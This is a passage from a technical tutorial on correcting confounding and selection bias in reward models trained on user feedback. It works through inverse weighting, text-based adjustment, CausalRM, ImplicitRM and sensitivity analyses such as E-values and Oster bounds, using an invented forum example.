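Let $e(x,c) = P(X=x \mid C=c)$ be the assignment propensity of text kind $x$ in group $c$. Inverse weighting counts each upvote on an answer of kind $x$ as $1/e(x,c)$ upvotes. Writing $1\{X=x\}$ for a variable that is 1 when the answer is of kind $x$ and 0 otherwise, the average of these weighted votes is

$$E\left[\frac{1\{X=x\}\,Y}{e(x,C)}\right] = \sum_c P(C=c)\,\frac{P(X=x\mid C=c)\,E[Y\mid X=x,C=c]}{e(x,c)}$$
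$$= \sum_c P(C=c)\,E[Y\mid X=x,C=c].$$

Dividing by the propensity cancels the frequency with which the group received that kind of text. This gives the formula for $E[Y(x)]$ derived earlier, which needs the same three conditions. If $e(x,c)$ is zero for some group, positivity fails and the division is impossible.

For the forum's 1,000 answers, the weighted upvotes are

$$\text{technical: } \frac{280}{0.8} + \frac{30}{0.2} = 350 + 150 = 500,$$
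$$\text{plain: } \frac{80}{0.2} + \frac{160}{0.8} = 400 + 200 = 600.$$

After reweighting, technical style gets 500 upvotes per 1,000 and plain style gets 600, which recovers the true 10-point penalty for technical style. To train a reward model this way, a developer multiplies each answer's loss by its weight. The Bradley-Terry gap then changes from +0.57 to −0.41.

With two thread types, averaging within each type is simpler than weighting and gives the same result. Weights become useful when $C$ contains dozens of variables and most combinations of them occur once or never, because a single model can still estimate one probability from all the variables.

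Now suppose the scrape dropped the thread type. The analyst knows only that half of all answers are technical, so every propensity is 0.5 and every weight is 2. The weighted totals are 620 and 480 per 1,000, so technical style again leads by 14 points. Other recorded variables help only if they carry information about the thread. A propensity model based on the day of posting would produce varied weights and might predict style a little, but it wouldn't remove the bias if the day is unrelated to thread type.

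Guessing the thread type accurately helps less than one might expect. Suppose a program guesses each thread's type, with errors unrelated to style or votes. The table shows the estimated effect of technical style when the analyst weights by the guessed type.

| Accuracy of the guess | Estimated effect of technical style |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | +14.0 points |
| 90% | +1.2 points |
| 95% | −3.6 points |
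| 99% | −8.5 points |
| 100% | −10.0 points |

At 90% accuracy the estimate still has the wrong sign, because the errors are concentrated in the cells with few answers. Of the 130 technical answers that the program places in casual threads, 40 come from expert threads, whose readers upvote far more.

### Text as a stand-in for a missing confounder

Even when a scrape has no thread labels, an answer's wording may indicate what kind of thread it came from. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) reviews the use of text to remove confounding. Researchers have used this approach to study the effect of tone in online debates and the effect of exercise on mood.

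Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, ask whether adding a theorem to a conference paper helps it get accepted. Papers on technical subjects tend to include theorems and may also have different acceptance rates. The data do not list the subject, but it can be inferred from the abstract. Veitch and colleagues assume that the words contain everything needed to adjust for such differences, and look for a summary of them short enough to work with.

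Their summary is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. They train the model on three tasks at once:

$$\text{loss} = (y - \hat Q(t,\lambda))^2 + \text{CrossEnt}(t, \hat g(\lambda)) + L_{\text{language}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the embedding, $t$ records whether the paper has a theorem, and $y$ is the outcome, whether the paper was accepted. The first term rewards accurate predictions of acceptance with and without a theorem. The cross-entropy term rewards an accurate propensity $\hat g$, and the last term trains the model to predict hidden words, so that it keeps the features that matter for understanding language. Veitch and colleagues prove that if adjusting for all the words would remove the confounding, then so would adjusting for a summary that preserves either the propensity or both predicted outcomes. The summary can therefore omit information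 that predicts only the theorem or only acceptance.

The proof relies on the same assumption about the words. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) points out that a propensity modelled from text is generally biased when the true confounder is missing, although it can work if some function converts it into the true propensity. In the forum, no function of a 90%-accurate guess can do that, so the table's second row is wrong.

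### When the text gives the assignment away

For a reward model, the feature under study is usually a property of the text itself, so an analyst who adjusts for the entire answer also adjusts for that feature. If the feature is technical style, for example, the probability that an answer is technical given all its words is 0 or 1, so positivity fails and half of the required weights are infinite.

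Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, discard the part of the text that only reveals the treatment. They train a model to predict two numbers for each text, its expected outcome with the property and its expected outcome without it, and then estimate the propensity from those two numbers alone. In the invented forum, an ideal model would assign every answer from an expert thread the pair (70% if technical, 80% if plain) and every answer from a casual thread the pair (30%, 40%). Each pair identifies the thread type without revealing the answer's actual style, and the propensities given the pairs are the correct 0.8 and 0.2. The model can do this only if something in the text other than the jargon indicates the thread type.

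In practice, networks often fail to discard the treatment. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a bound on what then happens. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach when it predicts the treatment from the text representation, and let $\alpha$ be a margin such as 0.1. Then

$$P(\alpha \le e \le 1-\alpha) \le R/\alpha.$$

The best classifier errs on a text of propensity $e$ with probability $\min(e, 1-e)$. This is at least $\alpha$ for every text with a propensity between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, so those texts contribute at least $\alpha$ times their share to the overall error rate $R$, and their share is at most $R/\alpha$. For example, if a classifier can recognise technical style with 1% error, at most 10% of answers can have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9.

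The bound comes with a warning sign, which is a propensity model that predicts style too accurately. In the forum, someone who knows only the thread type will guess an answer's style wrongly 20% of the time. A representation that allows fewer errors than that has encoded the style itself. With real data nobody knows this error rate, but a propensity model with an error near zero should cause alarm.

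Neubrander and colleagues suggest masking the words that define the treatment before the model learns its representation. They tested this on 1,000 simulated collections of documents, where the true effect was 0.5 and the raw comparison was off by 0.110. When they estimated propensities from the full text, an average of 99.98% of documents had propensities outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, and weighting reduced the error only to 0.090. After masking, 1.7% of documents were outside that range and the error was 0.009. They also tried erasing every linear trace of the treatment from the representation. This restored overlap but left the error at 0.110, because confounders by definition predict the treatment, so they were erased too.

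Masking requires a list of the words that define the treatment, and those words must not be needed for adjustment. Forum jargon breaks the second requirement, because a word like "eigenvalue" both makes an answer technical and shows that the thread is about linear algebra. Neubrander and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. Their method also had an advantage in these tests, since they defined the treatments by word lists.

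A developer with a forum dump can more simply estimate the propensity from the question alone. The question is written before the answer, so it can't encode the answer's style, and most questions could receive either a technical or a plain reply. This protects positivity but misses any confounder that only the answer reveals, such as the author's skill.

Randomised experiments do not fully separate treatment from content. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, generate texts that differ in a chosen feature by steering a language model's internals. They find that naive estimates of the feature's effect are still substantially biased because the text mixes the treatment with other information. They reduce this bias by residualising, or removing the part of the covariates that the treatment predicts.

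### Qualities that nearly always occur together

Positivity can hold but be close to failing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the condition to the underlying qualities that drive preference, since no individual text reaches every kind of reader. Using UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated other models' answers on several criteria, they varied the correlation between two qualities in the training data and measured accuracy on test cases where the relationship had shifted. Accuracy fell as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9.

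Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical near-violation of positivity rather than a failure of identification. If both qualities follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, about 14% of answers are above average in one and below average in the other, compared with 50% when the qualities are unrelated. The informative cases still exist, so with about five times as much data, a linear model would separate the two effects as precisely as it would if the qualities were uncorrelated. In their other experiment, on helpfulness and harmlessness, more data would not have helped when every prompt matched its rater's aim. A developer can tell these situations apart by counting the mismatched cases, but not from a drop in accuracy alone.

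### Extreme weights and large networks

Rare combinations of text and reader also receive the largest weights. Suppose only 5 of 500 answers in casual threads are technical, so their propensity is 0.01 and each has a weight of 100. A single extra upvote among the five then raises the estimated approval of technical style by 10 percentage points. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. The forum would have 405 technical answers (400 expert and 5 casual), but their effective sample size would be about 20.

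Analysts usually clip the weights, meaning they cap them at a maximum. With a cap of 10, the five casual answers count as 50 instead of 500. If they earn their expected share of upvotes, the weighted total is $350 + 15 = 365$. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights, 550, gives technical style 66% approval and a 6-point lead over plain style. Dividing by the original 1,000 gives 36.5% and a deficit of more than 23 points. Technical style actually trails by 10 points. Clipping makes the estimate steadier, but it largely removes casual readers from the calculation, and the result then depends on which denominator is used, a choice few papers discuss.

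Trimming drops the records with extreme propensities. Here it would leave only the expert threads, and the estimated effect would be correct for experts. The developer would have to acknowledge that the reward no longer describes casual readers.

Clipping can't be relied on when almost every weight is extreme. Neubrander and colleagues compared these repairs using Gui and Veitch's estimator on Amazon reviews with simulated purchase decisions, where only 2% to 6% of reviews had propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. In one setting with a yes-or-no outcome, the raw comparison was off by 15 percentage points and the clipped estimate by 17, while masking reduced the error to 3. In another, with a continuous outcome and strong confounding, clipping did slightly better than masking.

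Weights may also matter less in a large network than in the forum example. The forum's reward model learned one number for each style, averaged over experts and casual readers, and the weights changed that average. A network that also takes the question as input can distinguish the two kinds of thread and learn a separate upvote rate for each style in each kind. Giving the same weight to every record behind one of these rates doesn't change the rate, so with enough data the network learns 70%, 80%, 30% and 40% with or without weights. Similarly, a network large enough to fit every training label exactly can do so under any set of positive weights.

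Weights affect the result again when training stops early, when the network is too small to represent every cell, or when the thread type is recorded but not given to the network. A developer should therefore compare weighted and unweighted models on data that reflect the intended population before concluding that the weights helped. Doubly robust training adds an outcome model to the weights and tolerates an error in one of the two. Randomised data can help to build both.

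### CausalRM

In CausalRM, Wang, Pan and colleagues apply observation weights to reward modelling. They use responses with clicks, copies or upvotes attached, and correct for two problems. Some feedback is wrong, as when a user clicks by accident, and users are more likely to give feedback on texts they feel strongly about.

For the errors, CausalRM uses a modified loss that models how they arise, and Wang, Pan and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the ordinary loss under noise-free conditions. The standard way to build such a loss shows what it requires. Let $\rho_1$ be the probability that a liked response receives a negative mark and $\rho_0$ the probability that a disliked one receives a positive mark. A positive mark then counts as

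$$\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1} \text{ likes, and a negative mark as } \frac{-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1} \text{ likes,}$$

with dislikes making up the remainder to one. If $\rho_0 = 0.2$ and $\rho_1 = 0.1$, a positive mark counts as 1.14 likes and a negative mark as −0.29. The errors cancel on average, so a response that 70% of users like receives 69% positive marks and the correction returns 70%. The correction depends on knowing the error rates, which click logs do not contain.

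To correct for uneven feedback, CausalRM divides each record's loss by the probability that a user gives feedback on that response. This rebalances the corpus between responses that get a lot of feedback and those that get little, but it may not fix the bias among the users of a single response. Suppose 40 of 100 readers love a response and half of them vote, while the other 60 mildly dislike it and a tenth of them vote. The result is 20 upvotes and 6 downvotes, or 77% approval, when the true figure is 40%. The overall feedback rate is 26%, and dividing all 26 votes by 0.26 leaves approval at 77%. The correct weights are 2 for the upvotes and 10 for the downvotes, but they depend on how the silent readers felt, so these data are missing not at random, in the sense used for deleted texts.

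Wang, Pan and colleagues report that chatbots trained with the corrected rewards gained 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how chatbots handle harmful requests. If these are relative gains in a score that can't exceed 1, the comparison chatbot scored at most 0.67 on WildGuardMix. The gains combine the effects of the noise correction, the weights and the chatbot training, so they don't measure the contribution of the propensities alone.

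### ImplicitRM

Developers sometimes treat a user's silence as a dislike, even though it isn't one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can press and hold a response to add a Love reaction. The label is 1 for a response with the reaction and 0 for any other response.

ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues' method for clicks, copies and skips, starts from the equation introduced earlier, $Y = Y^* \cdot T$, in which a copy requires the user both to like the response ($Y^*=1$) and to act ($T=1$). A language model with fixed weights turns each prompt and response into an embedding $X$. Two small networks take $X$ as input and estimate the probability $\hat y(X)$ that the user likes the response and the probability $\hat t(X)$ that the user acts. Training repeats two steps.

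In one step, ImplicitRM sorts the records into four groups. A copied response certainly belongs to "liked and acted". An uncopied response could belong to any of the others, with these probabilities:

| Group | Probability if uncopied | With $\hat y = 0.6$, $\hat t = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked, would act | $(1-\hat y)\hat t/(1-\hat y\hat t)$ | 29% |
| Liked, would not act | $\hat y(1-\hat t)/(1-\hat y\hat t)$ | 43% |
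| Disliked, would not act | $(1-\hat y)(1-\hat t)/(1-\hat y\hat t)$ | 29% |

In the other step, ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as labels. With $w$ the current probability that the user liked the response, which is 1 for a copied response and 0.43 for an uncopied one in the example, the preference network minimises

$$-w\log \hat y(X) - (1-w)\log(1-\hat y(X)).$$

The action network minimises the same kind of loss, using the probability that the user would act. An uncopied response therefore counts as partly liked, whereas ordinary training would count it as simply disliked.

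Wang and colleagues had no logs with known true preferences, so they simulated copies from three datasets with explicit ratings. They called a response liked if its rating was on the better side of the median, and set the probability that a user would act to 1 for liked responses and 0.5 for disliked ones. They then masked or unmasked responses at random until a chosen share $\alpha$ of the liked responses had a copy. The table shows $R^2$, roughly the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

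| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied means disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Plain inverse weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best other method tested | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, although other methods had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. A chatbot trained with its rewards scored 0.93 on HarmBench, versus 0.84 with the uncorrected rewards. The improvement also held with five other underlying language models, so it does not depend on the default one, which was already a reward model.

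Plain inverse weighting barely improved on no correction, and a basic doubly robust version did worse than no correction on two of the three datasets. This is some, but not strong, evidence that weights do little in neural reward models. Wang and colleagues adapted both methods by counting uncopied responses as dislikes, and no positive weight can correct a like mislabelled as a dislike. They also trained only a small network on top of a fixed language model, so the result may not hold for a reward model in which every layer is trained.

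If the action probability $t$ is known, the data can be weighted to account for the hidden likes. Each copy counts as $1/t$ likes and $1 - 1/t$ dislikes, and each case without a copy counts as one dislike. If 60 of 100 users like a response and half of all users act, there are 30 copies, which count as 60 likes and −30 dislikes. The 70 cases without a copy add 70 dislikes, so the totals are 60 likes and 40 dislikes. The correction therefore depends on how the value of $t$ is obtained.

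The method is motivated by the problem that users copy factual answers far more readily than conversational ones. The simulation is easier because the masking is random and the probability of acting depends on the true label, not on the text, so all liked responses have the same chance of being copied. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, responses that 80% and 40% of users like have copy rates of 40% and 20%. The copy rate therefore ranks them correctly but is too low as a reward, which $R^2$ penalises. ImplicitRM's better HarmBench score suggests that it also improved some rankings, perhaps because it is less sensitive to false dislikes in a limited sample.

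When Wang and colleagues froze the action network, $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF dropped from 0.79 to 0.65. They conclude that the probability of acting varies between responses. But $R^2$ may instead have dropped because the frozen network set the overall level of that probability incorrectly. A network that learned one constant for all responses would have been a fairer comparison.

### Liking times acting

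Suppose users copy 30% of the responses of some kind. They may like 60% of these responses and copy half of the ones they like, or like 30% and copy all of those. Both explanations predict the same log, as does any other pair of probabilities whose product is 0.3. Wang and colleagues train the networks to maximise the likelihood of the observed copies, which depends on $\hat y$ and $\hat t$ only through their product.

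Repeating the two steps doesn't settle the matter. Let the true copy rate be $m$, and suppose the networks have reached some pair with $\hat y \hat t = m$. The average label for the preference network is then

$$m \cdot 1 + (1-m)\cdot\frac{\hat y(1-\hat t)}{1-\hat y\hat t} = m + \hat y - \hat y\hat t = \hat y.$$

The new target equals the current estimate, so training stops there. With $\hat y = 0.6$ and $\hat t = 0.5$, the preference estimate stays at 0.6, and with $\hat y = 0.3$ and $\hat t = 1$, it stays at 0.3.

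The equations don't determine which network represents liking, because swapping $\hat y$ and $\hat t$ swaps two of the groups and leaves the likelihood unchanged. If the networks started from identical values, they would remain identical and converge to $\sqrt m$. Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of conversational ones, but copy half of the factual ones they like and a tenth of the conversational ones. The copy rates are then 40% and 8%, and their square roots are 63% and 28%. The reward would be 1.47 points higher for factual answers, compared with 2.04 when every uncopied answer counts as a dislike, although the true difference is zero. Real networks start from different random values, so how the copy rate is split between them would depend on those values, the learning rate and when training stops.

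Wang and colleagues assume that liking and acting are independent once we know the text. That assumption lets them write the copy rate as a product of two separate probabilities, but it doesn't say what the two factors are. (Their simulation breaks it, since users there always act on responses they like. This does little harm, because the log depends only on how often users act when they like a response, and $\hat t$ can represent that.)

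They prove that the preference loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The proof adds the two "liked" groups to get $P(Y^*=1\mid Y,X)$ and averages over copied and uncopied cases to get $P(Y^*=1\mid X)$. That last quantity is the reward the method is supposed to find. Anyone who had the true group probabilities could compute it from them and the copy rate, without training a preference network. The theorem therefore assumes that the tie has already been resolved. It shows that the loss would preserve a correct split between liking and acting, but gives no reason to expect training to reach one.

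Several further assumptions would break the tie, all of them about users. If people act equally often on every kind of text they like, the copy rates rank the kinds of text correctly. If everybody also likes some kind of text, its copy rate equals the action probability. Forum archives rarely support the first assumption, and the contrast between factual and conversational answers contradicts it.

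Another possible assumption is that whether users like a text depends only on the text, and whether they act on liking it depends only on something else, such as their device. Suppose laptop users copy 40% of one kind of text and 20% of another, while phone users copy 10% and 5%. The ratio is two to one on both devices, so under this assumption people like the first kind twice as often, although the exact percentages they like remain unknown. If the ratios differed, the assumption would be false. This is one of the few assumptions here that can be tested against the log. ImplicitRM can't use this assumption as designed, because both of its networks take the same embedding as input.

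Explicit ratings from a random sample of users would provide a direct estimate of the share who like a response. Without ratings or a further assumption, a copy rate of $m$ shows only that this share lies between $m$ and 1. The range is 40% to 100% for the factual answers and 8% to 100% for the conversational ones, so the log is consistent with users preferring either kind.

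## Sensitivity analysis: how much hidden bias would overturn a reward

The ranges in the copying example are wide because they allow for users with any habit of acting. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst narrows such ranges by setting a limit on how strong the hidden bias can be, and reports every effect that fits both the data and that limit. The analyst can then raise the limit, which widens the range, until the range first includes zero. The limit at that point is the amount of hidden bias that would overturn the finding.

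### From the smoking debate to the E-value

The method began with the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, but in 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might lead people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) that if smoking had no effect on lung cancer, the predisposition would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. They added, in a passage Schield reproduces, that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

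Their argument supposes that smoking has no effect and that the predisposition is three times as common among smokers. Cancers among carriers are then three times as common per smoker as per non-smoker, and cancers among everyone else are no more common, so smokers' overall risk is at most three times that of non-smokers. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits a later author, Schlesselman, with a companion result that the predisposition would also have to multiply the cancer risk by at least nine.

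Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined these conditions into a stricter one. In forum terms, let $a$ be the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common among technical answers than among plain ones. Let $b$ be the largest ratio between the upvote rates at two levels of the confounder, for answers of the same style. Confounding can then inflate the ratio of upvote rates by at most the bounding factor

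$$B = \frac{ab}{a+b-1}.$$

The formula comes from a worst case in which the confounder multiplies the upvote rate by $b$ and is present in every technical answer but only a share $1/a$ of the plain ones. Technical answers then get $b$ times the base rate, plain ones get $1+(b-1)/a$ times, and the ratio of the two is $B$. Ding and VanderWeele prove that no confounder with the same $a$ and $b$ can produce a larger ratio, however many levels it has.

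If $a$ and $b$ are equal, they can explain away an observed ratio $R$ only if both reach

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

VanderWeele and Ding later named this number the E-value. A confounder with one ratio below the E-value can explain away the association only if its other ratio is above it. In an early study of smoking, $R$ was 10.73, which gives an E-value of 20.95. A confounder with $a = b = 10.73$ would satisfy the older conditions, but its bounding factor is only 5.63, so after adjusting for it, smokers would still have at least 1.91 times the risk of nonsmokers.

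Now take the invented forum after the scrape has dropped the thread labels. Technical answers have an upvote rate of 62% and plain ones 48%, so $R = 0.62/0.48 = 1.29$ and

$$E = 1.29 + \sqrt{1.29 \times 0.29} = 1.91.$$

Thread type is stronger than that. Expert threads supply 80% of technical answers and 20% of plain ones, so $a = 4$. Expert readers upvote technical answers 70/30 = 2.33 times as often as casual readers do, and plain answers twice as often, so $b$ is the larger ratio, 2.33. The bounding factor is $4 \times 2.33/(4+2.33-1) = 1.75$, which is more than 1.29, so thread type can reverse the sign of the effect. The true ratio could be as low as 1.29/1.75 = 0.74. It is 50/60 = 0.83, because the confounding in this forum is not the worst that $a$ and $b$ allow. By Ding and VanderWeele's formula for differences, the effect is at least −17 percentage points, and the true effect is −10.

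### Reading an E-value

After allowing for sampling error, a weaker confounder could be enough to explain the result. The 95% confidence interval for the forum's ratio starts at 1.15, which has an E-value of 1.57. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends reporting E-values for both the estimate and the confidence limit, naming specific confounders that might be missing, and comparing the E-values with how strongly measured variables relate to the outcome.

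The E-value also depends on how the analyst states the outcome. If we count missing upvotes instead of upvotes, the ratio becomes 52/38 = 1.37 and the E-value 2.08, although the data are the same. Reward models work in log-odds, which makes the formula easy to misapply. The forum's Bradley-Terry gap of 0.57 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.77, and putting that into the formula gives an E-value of 2.93, which makes the gap look far more robust than it is. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* accepts using the odds ratio directly only for outcomes rarer than about 15%. For common outcomes it takes the square root of the odds ratio first, which lowers the E-value to 1.99. Leppälä avoids the conversion with a bound stated entirely in odds ratios. Under that bound, a yes-or-no confounder equally related to style and to votes would need odds ratios of at least 4.86 with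 both to produce the gap. Thread type is above that threshold on both, with odds ratios of 16 with style and more than 5 with votes.

A high E-value does not show that a finding is true. With the thread labels restored, the correct ratio in favour of plain style is 60/50 = 1.2, and its E-value is 1.69, which is lower than the false finding's. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes an observational study in which women who took hormones after menopause had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. Those reductions have E-values between 2.7 and 3.4. The parallel randomised trial stopped early because heart disease was more common among the women who received hormones. Much of the later discussion attributed the discrepancy to the healthier habits of women who had chosen to take hormones.

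### A limit on the odds of assignment

The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed a model in 2006 that needs one number instead of two and works directly on the inverse weights. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, call it the marginal sensitivity model. Let $e(c)$ be the probability that an answer is technical given the recorded facts $c$, and let $e(c,u)$ be the same probability given the hidden factors $u$ as well. The model assumes that

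$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{e(c,u)/(1-e(c,u))}{e(c)/(1-e(c))} \le \Lambda.$$

Knowing the hidden factors can therefore change the odds of technical style by at most a factor of $\Lambda$ in either direction. $\Lambda = 1$ means no hidden confounding. The model doesn't limit how strongly the hidden factors influence votes, so it is more conservative than the E-value.

In the unlabelled forum, half of the answers are technical, so the observed odds are even. At $\Lambda = 2$ the true odds lie between 1/2 and 2, so the true propensity lies between 1/3 and 2/3 and each answer's weight between 1.5 and 3. To find the lowest possible approval of a style, we give its upvoted answers the smallest weight and its other answers the largest. For the highest approval, we do the opposite.

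$$\text{technical: } \frac{310 \times 1.5}{310 \times 1.5 + 190 \times 3} = 0.449 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{310 \times 3}{310 \times 3 + 190 \times 1.5} = 0.765$$
$$\text{plain: } \frac{240 \times 1.5}{240 \times 1.5 + 260 \times 3} = 0.316 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{240 \times 3}{240 \times 3 + 260 \times 1.5} = 0.649$$

The effect of technical style runs from 0.449 − 0.649 = −0.20 to 0.765 − 0.316 = +0.45.

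The same calculation is simpler in log-odds. With even observed odds, the weights can multiply or divide each style's odds of an upvote by at most $\Lambda$, so the Bradley-Terry gap lies within $0.57 \pm 2\ln\Lambda$. The gap's sign is undecided once $\Lambda$ exceeds $e^{0.57/2} = 1.33$.

Zhao and colleagues account for sampling error by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data. For the forum, this lowers the breaking point to about 1.17. A corpus a hundred times as large would raise it to 1.31, but no amount of data could raise it above 1.33.

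Dorn and Guo (2021) showed in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that these ranges are somewhat too wide, because the calculation ignores a constraint known from the data. Half of the 1,000 answers are technical, so the correct weights on those 500 answers must add up to 1,000, an average of 2. In the extreme cases above, they add up to 1,035 and 1,215. With an average of 2, only a third of the technical answers can have a weight of 3. Approval then lies between 46.5% and 71.5% for technical answers and between 36% and 61% for plain answers. The table gives the effect in percentage points with and without this constraint.

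| $\Lambda$ | Simple range | Narrowest valid range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +14 | +14 |
| 1.2 | +5.1 to +22.7 | +5.9 to +21.2 |
| 1.5 | −6.0 to +32.9 | −4.2 to +28.3 |
| 2 | −19.9 to +45.0 | −14.5 to +35.5 |
| 4 | −49.7 to +68.0 | −28.8 to +46.3 |

The narrower ranges raise the breaking point only from 1.33 to 1.37. Accounting for thread type requires $\Lambda = 4$, because the odds of technical style are even overall but 4 to 1 in expert threads and 1 to 4 in casual ones. An analyst who allowed for that much bias would get a range that includes the truth but is too wide to choose a style.

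The correct result is barely more robust. If the scrape had kept the thread labels, the analyst would find −10 points, but a further hidden confounder of strength $\Lambda = 1.40$ could remove the negative sign. We can rule out such a confounder only because we invented the forum.

Zhao and colleagues first define the model for missing data, so it can also bound how unevenly readers vote. In the earlier example, 40% of readers liked a response but 77% of voters approved of it, because its fans voted more often. Readers' odds of voting in that example differ from the overall odds by a factor of up to 3.2. With $\Lambda = 3.2$, the share of readers who like the response could be anywhere from 38% to 95%, a range that includes the true 40%.

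### Training against the worst case

A developer has to choose one chatbot, not a range. Kallus and Zhou turn the range into a rule for choosing. They start from a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as current medical practice, and score each new policy $\pi$ by how much worse than the baseline it could be:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{w}\ \big[\text{loss}_w(\pi) - \text{loss}_w(\pi_0)\big],$$

where each record's weight $w$ can lie anywhere between $1+\Lambda^{-1}(1/e-1)$ and $1+\Lambda(1/e-1)$. For a given policy, the worst weights are easy to find. As *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) explains, the search reduces to finding a single cut-off in a sorted list of records.

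If the baseline is among the permitted policies, the chosen policy's worst-case score can't be above zero, because the baseline itself has a score of zero. Kallus and Zhou therefore prove that if the true bias is within the limit, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow.

In the unlabelled forum at $\Lambda = 2$, a developer following the rule would keep whichever style the chatbot already uses, because switching from plain to technical could lose 14.5 points and switching from technical to plain could lose 35.5. At $\Lambda = 1.2$, which is too low a limit for this forum, a developer whose chatbot writes plain answers would switch to technical style and lose 10 points.

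Comparing the styles by their lowest possible approval doesn't help, because technical style still ranks higher. At $\Lambda = 2$, its lowest value is 46.5% and plain style's is 36%. When the observed odds are even, the limit lowers both styles' values by the same rule, so raising it never changes their order. Caution has an effect here only when the developer compares the two styles within one scenario, as Kallus and Zhou do.

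Kallus and Zhou tested their cautious rule on the hormone data, learning policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluating them on 13,594 women in the randomised trial. The outcome combined blood pressure with an invented benefit of treatment, whose size they varied. At moderate benefits, ordinary weighting produced harmful policies, while the cautious rule improved on treating nobody for some values of the limit. The cautious rule avoided harm but gained nothing when the treatment helped almost nobody, and it did worse than ordinary weighting when the treatment helped almost everybody, because it left too many women untreated. A developer who sets a high limit will similarly miss real improvements where the votes were trustworthy.

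Conclusions are more sensitive to hidden bias when decisions follow one another, as turns in a conversation do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work on sepsis care and on a trial with autistic children. In that work, comparisons between policies held up to limits on hidden bias above five when only one decision could be confounded, but the ranges became uninformative at a limit of about 1.5 when every decision could be. In a five-turn conversation with even odds at each turn, a factor of 1.5 per turn compounds to $1.5^5 = 7.6$.

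One could also train the reward model to minimise the largest loss that any permitted weights can produce. For a model that learns one upvote rate per style, the best prediction is then the value in the style's range closest to 50%. At $\Lambda = 2$ both ranges include 50%, so the model would predict 50% for each style and the reward gap would be zero. A chatbot trained on this reward would have no incentive to favour jargon, but it would also learn nothing from genuine preferences of the same size.

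A search found no published reward models that use such bounds in training or reporting. Related work tries to remove the confounding instead of bounding it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar changed the network's design. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) introduces CausalRM (distinct from the CausalRM described earlier), which changes how the model represents a text. Chatbots trained with it gained 1.5% in accuracy on mathematics problems like those in training and 1.1% on others. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes instrumental variables. A developer cannot tell from any of these results how much remaining bias the reward could withstand.

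### Oster bounds and Reddit's AI search

Another approach, from the economist Emily Oster, measures hidden bias relative to the variables already in the analysis. *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, the September 2026 audit of Reddit's AI search tool, applied it to forum comments. The auditors asked the tool 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments it used with others from the same threads. The tool was more likely to use formal comments and less likely to use comments about personal experience. But it might simply favour comments that answer the question directly, a quality the auditors did not measure.

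Oster's method starts from how far a coefficient moves when the analyst adds control variables. Let $\beta_0$ and $R_0$ be the coefficient and the share of variation explained before adding them, and $\beta_1$ and $R_1$ the same quantities afterwards. In its usual approximate form, the result is

$$\delta \approx \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_0-\beta_1}\cdot\frac{R_1-R_0}{R_{\max}-R_1},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the share that the hidden factors and the controls could explain together. A $\delta$ of 2 means that selection on hidden factors would have to be twice as strong as selection on the controls to reduce the coefficient to zero. Values below 1 suggest a fragile finding.

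The auditors added controls for each comment's score, position and age, which raised the explained share from 0.025 to 0.130. They also repeated the analysis using only direct replies to the original post. The table shows the odds ratios for selection, per standard deviation except for links.

| Feature of the comment | All comments | Direct replies only | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score within the thread | 2.88 | 2.86 | not reported |
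| Contains a link | 2.25 | 1.59 | 13.7 |
| Length | 1.79 | 1.77 | 3.4 |
| Formality | 1.49 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| Instructions ("should", "must") | 1.07 | 1.06 | 5.9 |
| Personal experience | 0.79 | 0.87 | 6.0 |

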